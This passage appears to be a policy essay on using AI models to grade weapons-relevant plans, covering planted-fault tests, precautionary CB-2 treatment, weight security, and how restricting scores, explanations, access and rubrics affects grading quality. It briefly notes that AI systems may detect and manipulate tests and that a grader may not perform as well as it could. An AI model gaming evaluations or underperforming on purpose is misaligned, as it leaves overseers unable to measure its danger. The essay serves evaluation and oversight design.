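Extra reviewers don't end this regress. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review its August Risk Report, and in 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms that the company published and called fair. The evaluation group METR had access to some unpublished evidence when it reviewed part of the February report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Reviews like these can find omissions and weak arguments, but a reviewer can't check the grader's mark on a plan without being able to tell whether the plan would work.

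Outcomes in the world can end the regress, but only for harmless experiments, because no responsible tester would try out a weapons plan.

Tests with known answers, such as planted faults, stop the regress a little earlier. They are more useful for ruling out that a grader is dangerous than for measuring how dangerous it is. If the grader misses most of the planted faults, it probably can't sort difficult plans. If it finds them all, testers learn only that its limit is somewhere above the test. A poor result also shows inability only if the grader performed as well as it could, and Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

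The third option is for the company to treat any grader that might exceed the experts on weapons-relevant work as over the CB-2 threshold, without waiting for proof. Anthropic already takes this approach to Mythos 5.1 at the lower CB-1 threshold.

The rule would cover some harmless graders, such as one that beats experts only at spotting arithmetic errors. If it applied only to graders shown to outperform experts, a company could avoid it by never making the comparison. It would work better if it applied by default to any grader that marks original weapons-relevant plans without an answer key, and if companies could exempt a grader by showing that it fails tests with known answers.

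Treating a model as over the threshold, as a precaution, is a much smaller burden for an internal grader than for a public model, which the developer may then have to withhold from millions of customers. The main burden for a grader is security. For models over CB-2, Anthropic's policy suggests protecting the weights at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

This makes the precautionary rule the most practical place to stop, at least for deciding how carefully to guard a grader. But the rule doesn't show whether the grader's marks are right, so a company could end up with a closely guarded grader that is no better than its experts. Finding out whether the marks are right requires comparing them with outcomes and known answers.

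### What protection costs in grading quality

Testers can reduce the hazard by using a weaker grader with strong reference answers. A good reference makes up for most gaps in the grader's knowledge, but the grader may mark down a valid approach that the reference leaves out. That risk is often acceptable for known weapons. For novel ones, there may be no expert who can write the reference. This measure also moves much of the hazard from the grader to the reference answers.

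Withholding a grader's explanations makes it less useful to someone trying to repair a faulty plan, but experts need those explanations to confirm a flaw or catch the grader's mistakes. A compromise is to let only a few specialists read the explanations and show everyone else just the score.

Testers could go further and release only a pass or a fail. This makes it harder to improve a plan by trial and error, but it also discards information. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and testers want to detect a small difference between two models. If they need 1,000 answers from each model with full scores, they need about 1,570 when half the answers pass and nearly 4,500 when only the top 5% pass. With an automatic grader, the extra answers mainly require more computing, unless the test has too few questions to supply that many independent answers.

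Restricting and logging access to a grader doesn't change the marks it gives, but it reduces outside scrutiny because fewer people can repeat the grading and find its errors. Companies can recover some of that scrutiny by giving selected outsiders access. Anthropic's (2026) policy history includes a 2024 plan to vet partners who need adjusted safeguards for safety testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with protocols for a secure on-site environment. The same arrangement could let outsiders examine a grader without taking it off-site.

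Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The contractor lapse suggests the inexpensive precaution of keeping logging separate from blocking, so that logs can stay on even though a grader may need its filters off to read dangerous answers.

Controlled storage of rubrics also limits scrutiny. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam found many faulty answers because outsiders could examine the questions, and a rubric that only five people have read could keep its mistakes for years. Secrecy does help grading quality in one way, because a model can't learn answers that never reach its training data. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations did leak into training data. A company can keep most of this benefit and still check the rubric by asking a second group of vetted specialists to answer the questions before they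 see the key.
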